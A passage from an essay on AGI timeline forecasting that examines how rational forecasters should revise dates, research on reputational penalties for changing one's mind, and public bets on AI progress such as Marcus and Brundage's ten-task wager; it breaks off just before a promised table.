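Both tests rely on a rational forecaster being unable to predict her own next revision, which holds for both probabilities and means. For means, the tester also needs to know how wide the forecast was, because the expected movement equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. Without that information, the tester can't tell whether a ten-year swing is excessive.

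A forecaster who updates correctly should expect no change, on average, in her mean, but she can expect a change in her median, which is what AGI forecasters mostly publish. Take someone who gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050, so that her median is 2030. A report due next week will move her probability for 2030 to either 80% or 40%, and she considers the two equally likely. Her median will stay at 2030 in the first case and jump to 2050 in the second, so she can expect next week's median to be 2040 on average, ten years later than the one she publishes today. Her mean is 2038 today and will be either 2034 or 2042 next week, which average to 2038.

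A second problem is that a forecaster's median date for AGI should move later as years pass without it, as Ruth's table showed. It should move further if the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chances of AGI, because each year without it is weak evidence that those chances are lower than she thought.

The probability of AGI by a fixed year should shrink in the same way. Suppose Ruth had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year if it hadn't already arrived. At the start of 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 would then be 41%. If AGI keeps not arriving, the figure at the start of each following year is 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and zero. Every revision is downward, and an outsider who assumed AGI would not arrive could have predicted each one. Total movement is 0.034, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.24. By both tests, Ruth appears to be releasing bad news gradually, even though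 she has followed the rules of probability exactly.

This is the reverse of the politician's gaffe. If AGI arrives, the forecaster's probability will jump to 100%. That jump would balance the slow decline on average, but until it happens we see only the decline. So a run of postponements doesn't show that she is revising reluctantly. It also doesn't show that her method works, because someone who should lose confidence in that method would also postpone.

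A forecaster who keeps the same date as time passes is still changing her forecast. If her median was 2032 in 2026 and is still 2032 in 2029, her expected wait has halved from six years to three. She needs a good reason for that change, such as faster progress than she expected. By contrast, if Anton gives AGI a 1% chance each year, he has almost nothing to explain when a year passes without it, because he thought that was 99% likely.

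### What reputation rewards

The revisions that make a forecaster look good may depend on her age. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who invests in a project over several years while others judge how well he learns. A fast learner gets useful information early and acts on it boldly, so the manager at first exaggerates his response to new information in order to look like a fast learner. Later he becomes too conservative, because a big change of course would suggest that the information behind his early choices wasn't so good.

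In the earlier illustration, the young manager has a negative *c*. If the consensus is 2040, his honest view is 2032 and *c* is −0.2, he announces 2030. As he becomes established, *c* turns positive and he begins to revise too little. For AGI, this would mean that newcomers announce dates more extreme than they believe and are then reluctant to change them in middle age. This reluctance is hard to test for, though, because a forecaster who has followed a field for twenty years may simply have a stronger prior.

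Another theory is that mediocre forecasters imitate able ones. Clients may see a forecaster's revisions long before they see the outcome, so mediocre forecasters might revise the way able ones typically do, even though this makes their forecasts less accurate. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested this theory against real forecasts. If it were right, forecasters' biases should lean towards the patterns found among people with small errors, but they leaned towards the patterns of people with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and concluded that ordinary errors of judgement fit the data better.

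That seriously weakens the idea that reputation explains biased forecasts, but it only rules out reputation-seeking through imitation. A forecaster could still avoid revising his forecast because a reversal would embarrass him.

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gemmi and Valchev came closer to the comparison needed to detect lock-in by examining forecasts made with and without strategic incentives. In surveys of professional forecasters, individuals overreacted to their private information and underreacted to public information. This pattern disappeared in data where the incentives were absent. Gemmi and Valchev attribute it to forecasters' incentive to differ from one another, since anyone who relies on public news will make the same forecast as everyone else.

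If AGI forecasters face the same incentive, we should expect them to give too much weight to their own theory or a private conversation at a laboratory, and too little to a public benchmark result. This would look much like lock-in, but the motive would be to stand out, and it would be just as strong in someone who had never published a date.

Records of stock analysts from 1990 to 2008 fit lock-in better. When analysts had forecast a company's earnings well away from the consensus and the results then surprised in the opposite direction, they adjusted their forecasts for later quarters less than their colleagues did. They seemed reluctant to leave a conspicuous position. But analysts who break with the consensus may also know something about the company, or believe they do, and one quarter's results might not change their minds. The finding leaves open whether they were protecting their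 reputation, their self-image or a view they still held.

### Excuses after a miss

Some experts never revise their forecasts, because they don't accept that they were wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over many years for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary on the blog Slate Star Codex, leading pundits generally did no better than chance, and only a small subset did slightly better.

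Tetlock also catalogued what experts said when their predictions failed. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two of the classic defences. In the "close-call counterfactual", the expert argues that the predicted outcome almost happened, and in "off-on-timing", that it will happen eventually. Vague wording also protects experts. A prediction that something "might happen, all else equal" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because all else is never equal and "might" can mean a 10% chance or a 90% one.

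People in both camps could use these defences. Someone who forecast AGI for 2027 can say it is a year or two late. A sceptic who forecast that progress would stall can say the stall is still coming, or that it was about to begin when someone happened to find a new training method.

A forecaster who says she was "off on timing" may be right. Ruth's forecast in the first section put half its probability after 2032, so when she says in 2033 that AGI is probably still coming, she is repeating her original forecast. A forecaster who had called AGI by 2032 nearly certain can't claim that. To tell the excuse from an honest update, we can look at what the forecaster had written about later years and whether she became less confident in the reasoning behind the date after the forecast missed.

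Tetlock also found that the experts whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Defending a well-known position in public might make people worse forecasters, but journalists also prefer guests who sound certain, so the experts they chose may already have been overconfident. The finding also concerns accuracy rather than revision, and famous experts could be wrong more often yet still revise as readily as anyone else.

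### Small steps without lock-in

Accurate forecasters also tend to change their forecasts a little at a time, so small revisions don't by themselves show that someone is protecting a reputation. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski, Tetlock and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of how people update real forecasts, followed 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions over four years. The scoring system rewarded participants for reporting the probability they really believed, and the most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts.

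The average participant made two forecasts per question, and a typical update moved the probability by 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), where always answering 50% gets 0.5. The predicted score was 0.36 for a participant with average habits, 0.33 if her updates were about half the usual size, and 0.39 if they were about 50% larger than usual. The "superforecasters", the top 2% whom the organisers picked each season, later averaged about five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time.

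People who updated in small steps made more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The small steps themselves did not cause most of their accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating every participant's forecasts with smaller or larger updates. Shrinking the updates made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made the forecasts only 0.3% better. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones, so under-reaction was common, but it reduced accuracy very little.

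This can be consistent with the 20% excess movement in tournament forecasts, and with the excess volatility Atanasov and colleagues found in their own data, because a forecaster can move too much in total and still finish short of where she should be. If she goes from 50% to 70%, back to 55% and then to 65%, she has moved 45 points in total for a net rise of 15, and the evidence may have justified 80%.

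Forecasters might revise too little because they misjudge how strong each piece of evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An AGI forecaster with this bias would revise too much after every product launch and too little after a result that should have changed her mind. Critics would read the underreaction as lock-in, but she would underreact even if she had no reputation to protect.

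Participants in the tournament could also re-enter their existing forecast, and about a fifth of the average person's entries were repeats of this kind. People who repeated their forecasts more often were somewhat less accurate. How often they did so was unrelated to the size of their updates, so deciding whether to change a forecast seems to be separate from deciding how much to change it. For AGI forecasters, regularly announcing that nothing has changed may therefore be a worse sign than regularly moving a forecast by six months.

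Reputation can also lead forecasters to make small revisions. Atanasov and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Robert Fildes and others, in which company experts adjusted forecasts from statistical models. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them, possibly because experts were making small changes to show that they were paying attention. An AGI forecaster who shifts her date by three months before every conference could be doing the same, in which case she would be revising too much.

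It is unclear how far the tournament's findings apply to AGI forecasts. The typical question stayed open for less than three months, and participants soon saw their scores. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small updates may suit subjects where news arrives gradually, but may not suit ones like drug trials, where a single announcement can settle most of the question. People who expect AGI soon often expect such announcements in AI too. If they are right, a good forecaster will sometimes have to move her AGI date by ten years after one announcement.

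## How do audiences judge experts who change their minds?

Reputational lock-in can occur only if experts are penalized for changing their minds, or at least fear they will be. Experimenters have found such a penalty for executives and politicians. Scientists who admit a mistake are mostly judged more favorably than those who deny it, and scientists seem to overestimate how harshly their colleagues would judge them for admitting one. None of these experiments involved AGI forecasters, so applying the results to them is an inference.

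### Credit for seeing it through

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) studied how observers judge escalation of commitment. In its first experiment, 429 American adults read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product's development when a rival launched a better one. In one version the executive paid to finish the product anyway, and in the other the executive abandoned it.

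Readers rated the executive who persisted higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). Both gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap in perceived ability was only 0.18 and could be chance. Readers also found the persistent executive funnier (*d* = 0.29), although nothing in the story gave them grounds to judge humor, so part of the effect may reflect a generally favorable impression.

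Observers also acted on this judgement when money was at stake. In the second experiment, 602 people could send any share of a small bonus to a stranger, knowing that the amount would be tripled and that the stranger would decide how much to return. On average, they sent 60% to strangers who had supposedly chosen to finish the product and 47% to those who had supposedly abandoned it (*d* = 0.34). A third experiment put 1,589 people in the stranger's place. Those who chose to finish the product returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who abandoned it, so observers had some reason to trust the first group more.

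People in the third experiment were no more likely to carry on when they knew the other player would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed how others would judge them and act on it even when alone. If so, comparing a forecaster's signed and anonymous forecasts would miss some lock-in, because she would protect her reputation in both. But the result fits just as well with people carrying on for reasons unrelated to reputation.

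In a dissertation that preceded the article, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who carried on after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped, but the pattern reversed when there was no prior investment. Observers seem to value following through, so it is uncertain whether the finding applies to forecasts. Ruth breaks no promise by learning that 2032 was too early, though subscribers who turned down training courses because of her forecast may feel that she did.

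### Politicians who reverse

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) asked people to judge politicians who had taken either a moral or a pragmatic stand on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and then changed their minds. They thought audiences might see a moral change of mind as either hypocritical or brave. According to the University of Utah, leaders who took a moral stand looked inspiring at first but ended up looking worse if they reversed it. Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* reports that people judged the reversal more harshly when they disagreed with the new view. Fradera writes in the British Psychological Society's research digest that politicians who attributed their change to a transformative event looked braver but no less hypocritical.

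Reversals also hurt politicians' reputations on ordinary policy questions. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, showed 2,694 people a candidate who either kept or changed a position on asylum seekers after taking office. Keeping the position raised the candidate's favourability and perceived competence, while changing it lowered both. *The Way She Moves*, a survey experiment in Flanders with 6,957 respondents, notes that political scientists Tomz and Van Houweling also found that repositioning hurts politicians. The Flemish respondents thought less of politicians who changed position frequently, and on most measures they were no harsher on women than on men.

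LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip-flop* (2022) reports that people in Gooch's experiment thought better of the candidate when voters, journalists or activists attacked the candidate for flip-flopping. It also reports that a persuasive justification softens the penalty for changing position, and that people mind a recent switch more than an old one.

How sure the person sounded beforehand may matter more than whether the subject was moral. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* describes experiments by the psychologist Jacob Teeny in which people who had expressed more certainty seemed more hypocritical when they contradicted themselves, because the contradiction was more surprising. This was also true for positions with no moral content. Audiences should therefore judge a forecaster who called AGI by 2028 "basically certain" more harshly for moving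 to 2032 than one who gave that a 21% chance, provided they heard the 21%.

In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (2023), the philosopher Kyle Fritz questions how much these studies show about changing one's mind, because they leave out details people normally use to tell a genuine change from pandering. A politician often has votes to gain by switching, and a reader who knows nothing else may reasonably suspect a motive. On that reading, people are punishing insincerity that they have inferred from too little information. Ruth's reputation would then suffer little from a revision that loses her subscribers, and more from one she announces a week after joining a company whose business plan assumes the new date.

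### Scientists who admit a mistake

Studies of scientists mostly find the opposite. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate "Researcher X", who had found an interesting result and published it, and then to rate X again after various accounts of what happened next. The table gives the change in X's perceived ability and ethics for four of these accounts, in Cohen's *d*.

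| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated it, failed to get the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated it, failed to get the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Researchers who published a failure to reproduce their own result gained as much in perceived ability as those who were proved right, and more in perceived ethics. When someone else failed to reproduce the result, the original researcher's ratings fell, especially if they criticised the new study. Their ratings rose if they agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a further study to find out why the results differed. The 428 students and 313 psychology researchers surveyed gave similar answers, though neither sample was representative.

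*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* draws a gloomier lesson from these surveys, that scientists may be right to fear a failed replication. Both readings can hold, because being wrong and admitting it affect a scientist's reputation separately. When everybody has already heard about the failure, X's reputation has already suffered, and admitting the mistake can only help. Ruth's case is harder because few readers can tell that 2032 has become unlikely until she tells them, so her revision reveals the mistake as well as admitting it. The closest match is the second row of the table, where X could have kept quiet and the disclosure still raised X's standing.

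Greater esteem may not bring an expert greater rewards. Ebersole and colleagues also described one scientist with boring but certain results and another with exciting but uncertain results. Researchers tended to call the first the better and more ethical scientist, but by wide margins they expected the second to get a job, keep it and be celebrated more. A conference organiser could likewise admire Ruth for moving her forecast to 2040 but invite someone who still says 2029. Surveys that measure only perceived ability and ethics can't detect that kind of penalty.

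Admitting doubt may also improve an expert's reputation less than it first appears to. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had German-speaking volunteers read invented interviews with a psychologist. In their first study, with 337 people, the psychologist either doubted one of his own old findings or said he had no doubts about it. The doubter scored slightly higher for integrity and benevolence, and about the same for expertise. But this comparison couldn't show whether doubt had helped him or certainty had hurt him.

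The second study therefore added a version in which the psychologist expressed neither doubt nor certainty about his findings. On a six-point scale of integrity and benevolence, 288 readers gave the doubter 5.00, the neutral psychologist 4.79 and the one who called his findings definite 4.23. For expertise, the scores in the same order were 5.14, 5.10 and 4.56. The doubter's small lead over the neutral psychologist could be due to chance on both measures, but the confident one scored clearly lower.

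If this carries over to AGI, the safest course for a forecaster's reputation is to stop mentioning an old date rather than defend or revise it. Ebersole and colleagues did find that moving on was the most damaging response, but they told their respondents that X had moved on. Readers of a newsletter would have to notice for themselves that its author had stopped giving a date. So a forecaster worried about her reputation might leave a gap in the record, where we would expect her to stick to her old date.

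Altenmüller and colleagues found a clearer benefit from promising to work differently. When 322 people rated a psychologist in a separate interview, he scored 4.98 for integrity and benevolence if he said he would adopt new safeguards in his research, 4.38 if he was undecided and 4.03 if he refused. In the first study, it made no difference whether he promised some reforms or many. Audiences may therefore not reward substance, and a forecaster could perhaps get the same credit by announcing a "new methodology" that changes very little.

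The type of mistake probably also matters. Altenmüller and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a science blogger who admitted an error gained in perceived integrity and benevolence but lost in perceived expertise. They suggest that the blogger had admitted to a careless overstatement, while the psychologist in their own study said that he had since learned better methods. Ruth should lose less reputation by saying that she has built a better model than by saying that she misread a graph.

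### The penalty people expect

A forecaster can stay locked in to a public date just because she overestimates the penalty for changing it. In the previous section, a forecaster with a fixed penalty of 16 kept her stated date until it was more than four years from her belief. If the penalty is really 4, she should change her date once the gap passes two years. She may never discover her mistake, because she rarely changes her date and so rarely sees the actual penalty.

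Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, compared the two penalties directly. They asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. Some imagined a finding of their own that they were proud of, and others imagined a prominent finding by someone else. In this scenario, the original scientist then posted online either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or "I still think the effect is real". The table shows the average damage to reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

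| | Admitted being wrong | Stood by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Damage people expected to their own reputation | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Damage people reported to someone else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People expected much more damage to their own reputations than they reported doing to other people's. The gap was 0.63 across both kinds of response, or about one standard deviation. Admitting the mistake reduced the damage to someone else's reputation by about half a standard deviation.

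The top row supports the theory of lock-in less than it appears to, because scientists expected nearly the same damage whether or not they admitted the mistake. So they mainly feared the failed replication. They seemed to get the direction of admission's effect wrong on only one measure, suspicion of their other work. They expected slightly more suspicion if they admitted the mistake (3.04) than if they didn't (2.86), but people judging someone else were less suspicious after an admission (2.05 against 2.27). Fetterman and Sassenberg remark that this makes it more curious that scientists so seldom admit to being wrong.

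The lower row may also differ from the actual penalty. People imagining their own case answered questions that began "Other scientists would…", while people judging someone else answered questions that began "I would…". If most scientists think they are fairer than their colleagues, or like to appear so, the two sets of answers would differ even if everyone's fears were accurate. Fetterman and Sassenberg accept that some people may have reported what they ought to think. They also recruited many participants through Twitter, where enthusiasts for replication may have been overrepresented.

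*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, 44% of whom said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of those cases. Those who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% that the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% that they didn't want to hurt their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% mentioned worry about how it would look.

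Fear for their reputation therefore keeps some scientists silent, but only a minority give it as a reason. They may be understating it, since it is more comfortable to believe that they aren't sure enough yet. About half of those who had lost confidence in their findings attributed this to questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. Confessing to that is much worse than admitting that a forecast based on honest work was wrong, so AGI forecasters ought to find disclosure easier. Those who publish with colleagues will share scientists' worry about co-authors, and outsiders could easily mistake that worry for pride.

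### Forecasts that change before the event

Weather forecasting is the closest of these cases to AGI timelines, because forecasters revise a prediction of a single event while people wait for it. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn use the case in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020) to show how forecasters who stay consistent to preserve trust may lose more of it by being wrong.

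In one experiment, 363 students advised imaginary schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, a student saw a Monday forecast and a Tuesday forecast for Wednesday's snow, made a decision and then learned how much had fallen. Trust, which students rated on a six-point scale, averaged 3.21 when the two forecasts agreed and 3.07 when they differed (*d* = 0.24). It averaged 3.35 when the Tuesday forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong (*d* = 0.79). Changing a forecast therefore reduced trust about a third as much as getting it wrong.

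Forecasters whose final forecast was wrong got no detectable credit for having stuck to it. This may be partly because the changes in those rounds were only one inch, compared with two inches in the rounds where the final forecast was right.

Half of the students also saw a probability of heavy snow next to the predicted depth, which made no difference to how they reacted to changes. This is discouraging for forecasters who hope that publishing a full spread of probabilities will make audiences more tolerant of revisions. But in the experiment, heavy snow fell half the time whether the stated chance was 30% or 60%, so the students may have learned to ignore the probabilities.

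The main obstacle to applying this to AGI is that the students learned the outcome within a few minutes, so accuracy could outweigh consistency in their judgments. Ruth's readers can't yet tell whether she is accurate, so for now they can penalize her only for changing her forecast. That penalty is small, but a forecaster who expects to be judged mostly in the next year or two has reason to weigh it heavily.

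### What would make an AGI revision costly?

An AGI date is a factual claim, so it should be closer to the snowfall and replication cases than to the death penalty case. Many forecasters nonetheless attach a moral demand to the date. If Ruth has written that anyone planning for 2040 is gambling with other people's children, her own move to 2040 will look to readers like abandoning a cause, and the results for moral stands become relevant. The same would be true of Anton if he had called short timelines a fraud on the public. Either of them could change a date with less damage to their reputation if they had not attached a moral demand to it.

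The audience's expertise seems to matter less than what it thinks the speaker's job is. Ebersole and colleagues got similar answers about scientists from the public and from psychology researchers, but members of the public also rated executives and politicians lower for changing course. People may expect a scientist to follow the evidence and a leader to stick to a position. Public AGI forecasters often do both jobs, sometimes in the same interview, so the penalty for changing a forecast could depend on whether listeners took the original date as a research result or as a call to action.

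Giving reasons should help in either role. In SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, Teeny advises describing the arguments that changed your mind, or presenting yourself from the start as someone whom good arguments can move. A forecaster can do the second by publishing in advance what would change her date. But a reason works only on people who accept it. Ebersole and colleagues told everyone that the replication had failed, whereas AGI forecasters' readers disagree about whether a year of flat progress means anything. A reader who thinks 2032 is still right will see a move to 2040 as giving in to pressure.

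Repeated changes probably damage a forecaster's reputation more than a single one, and the Flemish result suggests the same. Burgeno and Joslyn also cite evidence that people who see a snow forecast rise from four inches to six expect it to keep rising. Readers who see a date move from 2028 to 2030 might similarly expect 2032. This is unfair to forecasters, whose median dates should move a little later each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Ruth could reduce the damage by saying in advance roughly how far her date will move if nothing happens, so that the annual change fits her forecast.

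The direction of a change matters too, because listeners like people who come round to their view. PoliSciData's *Changing Positions Can Hurt Politicians*, a summary of two survey experiments by Doherty, Dowling and Miller, reports that switching hurts "unless most voters already agree". Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which someone conceded a brief argument. Onlookers thought less of the person who conceded, but the opponent thought more of that person.

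If Ruth moves her forecast from 2032 to 2040, Anton may praise her honesty, but he still won't subscribe to her newsletter. Her paying subscribers chose her when she said 2032. Anton would face the same problem if he shortened his timeline. Ebersole and colleagues say future studies should examine disputes between rival camps. Their own respondents judged Researcher X without belonging to one.

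## What do public bets do to a forecaster's position?

Most people who have lost well-known bets about AI progress have admitted it, two of them long before they had to. Not all of them changed their wider view of AI, and some of the bets were poor tests of that view.

A bet ought to make a forecast easier to revise. Both sides agree in writing beforehand how it will be settled, which leaves less room for the "almost happened" and "just early" defences that Tetlock collected from political experts. Revising the forecast also doesn't change the stakes. If Ruth has bet $1,000 on a 2032 forecast, she can announce in 2029 that she expects to lose without changing what she will owe if she does. A forecaster whose salary depends on short timelines is less free to announce a change of mind.

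But a public bet also commits a forecaster to one side of a question in writing, against a rival who would enjoy seeing her lose. Laboratory studies of commitment suggest that merely writing an answer down makes it harder to give up. The forecaster then has years to collect reasons why she will win. She may also think less about whether AGI is close and more about whether a particular demonstration meets the terms of the bet.

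### Ten to one

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours. Two need expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain-language instructions. The other four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

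If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Call *p* the probability that AI manages eight. Brundage breaks even when

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. To see how demanding that is, suppose the ten tasks were equally likely and independent of one another. Each would need about an 89% chance for Brundage to have a 91% chance of getting eight. In reality they aren't independent, because one better model would help with most of them.

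The same calculation reveals very little about Marcus's beliefs. He profits on average as long as *p* is below 91%, so a person who thought Brundage would probably win, at 85%, should take Marcus's side just as readily as a person who put *p* at 1%. Marcus and Brundage later added a note that rightly advises readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Brundage's beliefs are easier to infer, though not with certainty. The note describes the bet as a test of views he had already stated. A forecaster who has publicly called something nearly certain may accept unfavorable terms because refusing would look like backing down. If she privately believed 80%, these terms would cost her $2,400 on average, and she might think it worth paying that to seem sincere. Nothing suggests that Brundage did this, but reputational lock-in could influence a bet this way before any evidence has come in.

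Both men also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the winner only decides where the money goes. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good per dollar as his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, a fifth of his $20,000 stake, and winning gains him the equivalent of $400, a fifth of Marcus's $2,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so his break-even point stays at 91%, but he is risking less.

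Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad deal. In January 2025, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, showed 54 forecasters giving him a 17% chance. At that probability, a fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410. The gap between 91% and 17% makes the result more informative than most. If AI falls short of eight tasks, someone who had found both figures equally believable should then favour the lower one by about nine to one.

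### Deciding which tasks count

Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, it must also do two of the four hardest for Brundage to win. Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that very few humans could write a Pulitzer-level book or make a Nobel-level discovery, so the bar is arguably above AGI. One offered to take Marcus's side even if AI had to do only six or seven tasks. Others objected that some tasks might be too easy, since a single legal brief without a made-up case could be a fluke, and 10,000 lines of code might be an easy program or a very hard one.

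Some commentators complained that Brundage had been too easy on Marcus. Marcus's public criticism is that today's AI doesn't really understand things, and he could win this bet even if that criticism were badly wrong. Brundage could lose even if AGI arrived a year later. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of the generality in "artificial general intelligence", but they did not agree that success on only seven would be evidence against it.

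A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will have broad discretion and may take months to decide. They are supposed to ask whether a task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, even if nobody had tried it. The guide is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This protects Brundage from losing just because no company wanted to build a system for a task such as writing obituaries. But the judges may have to estimate what a system would have done, and the loser can then blame their estimate.

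The mathematics task has already changed. The AI originally had to handle "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. Under the softened version, the judges would use 20 papers from different areas whose proofs rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or on results that can be traced back to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. The limit was still to be announced. This narrowed the material, but the AI must succeed on all 20 papers. If it could handle 95% of such papers, it would get a perfect score only about 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of 99.5% per paper to have a 90% chance of passing. Both bettors made the change openly, unlike a forecaster who quietly redefines AGI when her date arrives.

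The evidence on the score so far comes mainly from Marcus's side. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In December he judged himself correct, writing in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". Taylor agreed in *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review of many people's forecasts, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The same review quotes a 2025 forecast by Brundage of something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Both men were therefore still forecasting what they had bet on during the first year of the bet. Neither had much reason to change his forecast, since Brundage had never said that AI would solve eight tasks in 2025.

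Those assessments are already old. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described AI systems finishing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. This is only partly relevant to the coding task, because Redwood was describing work that is easy to check, while the bet asks for bug-free code that a non-expert could commission. On the literary side, *Hurtling through 2026*, from August, describes a forecaster who asked two AI models whether AI could yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure as good as a favourite of his. Both answered that it clearly couldn't.

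Marcus could also lose the bet, pay the $2,000 and keep his view without contradicting anything he has written. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and the bet is a list of individual tasks. The bet is consistent with that argument because "strong evidence" falls short of sufficient evidence, and the judges may also consider how general the winning systems are.

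### Conceding early

In 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against a claim then circulating that AI had a better than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. According to the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* on Manifold, they would win if no more than one item on a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The list included a high score on competition mathematics, an olympiad gold medal and a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything.

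The bet was an awkward test of a 30% claim because the odds were even. Anyone taking the other side needed to think two milestones were more likely than not. Someone who believed there was a 30% chance of danger, and thought the milestones were no more likely than the danger, could sensibly refuse. All the milestones could also be reached without any danger following.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Barnett conceded two days later. He wrote that he hadn't lost yet but very probably would, and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. Barnett didn't ask Besiroglu to concede, but Besiroglu also paid. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if AI progress turned out to be slow.

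Barnett gave two reasons in a comment on Manifold. His timelines had been "simply too long", and he had not thought carefully about the milestones, which past trends already suggested AI would reach unless progress slowed considerably. Someone who lost a bet and wanted to protect his earlier view could have given only the second reason and blamed the choice of milestones. Barnett accepted both, so in this case his broader timeline changed too.

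Barnett moved only part of the way towards expecting rapid progress. Taylor records that in 2025 he expected the AI 2027 scenario to look roughly right "based on vibes" until about 2029, but did not expect US economic growth above 15% in any year up to then. Besiroglu changed sides, despite his earlier public bet against rapid progress. He bet Litt, at three to one in his own favour, that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for $100,000 or less each.

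In January 2023, while the first bet was still running, Barnett also took the optimistic side of a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. He bet that by 2029 an AI would earn As on most of a set of Caplan's exams. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Caplan marked the paper himself and gave it the A even though he takes pride in his record of winning public bets. But the bet was about economics exams, so it did not commit him to an AGI date that he might later have to revise.

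### Claiming victory early

The winner of a bet can be harder to persuade than the loser. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 AI could draw three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The AI would get ten attempts at each scene, and at least one had to be right in every detail. Vitor had written that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI.

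Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he marked its robot farmer leniently to allow for the change. Commenters objected so strongly that Edwin Chen, whose company employs people to evaluate AI output, had his own team grade the pictures. The table shows the scores over three years, as Alexander reported them in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

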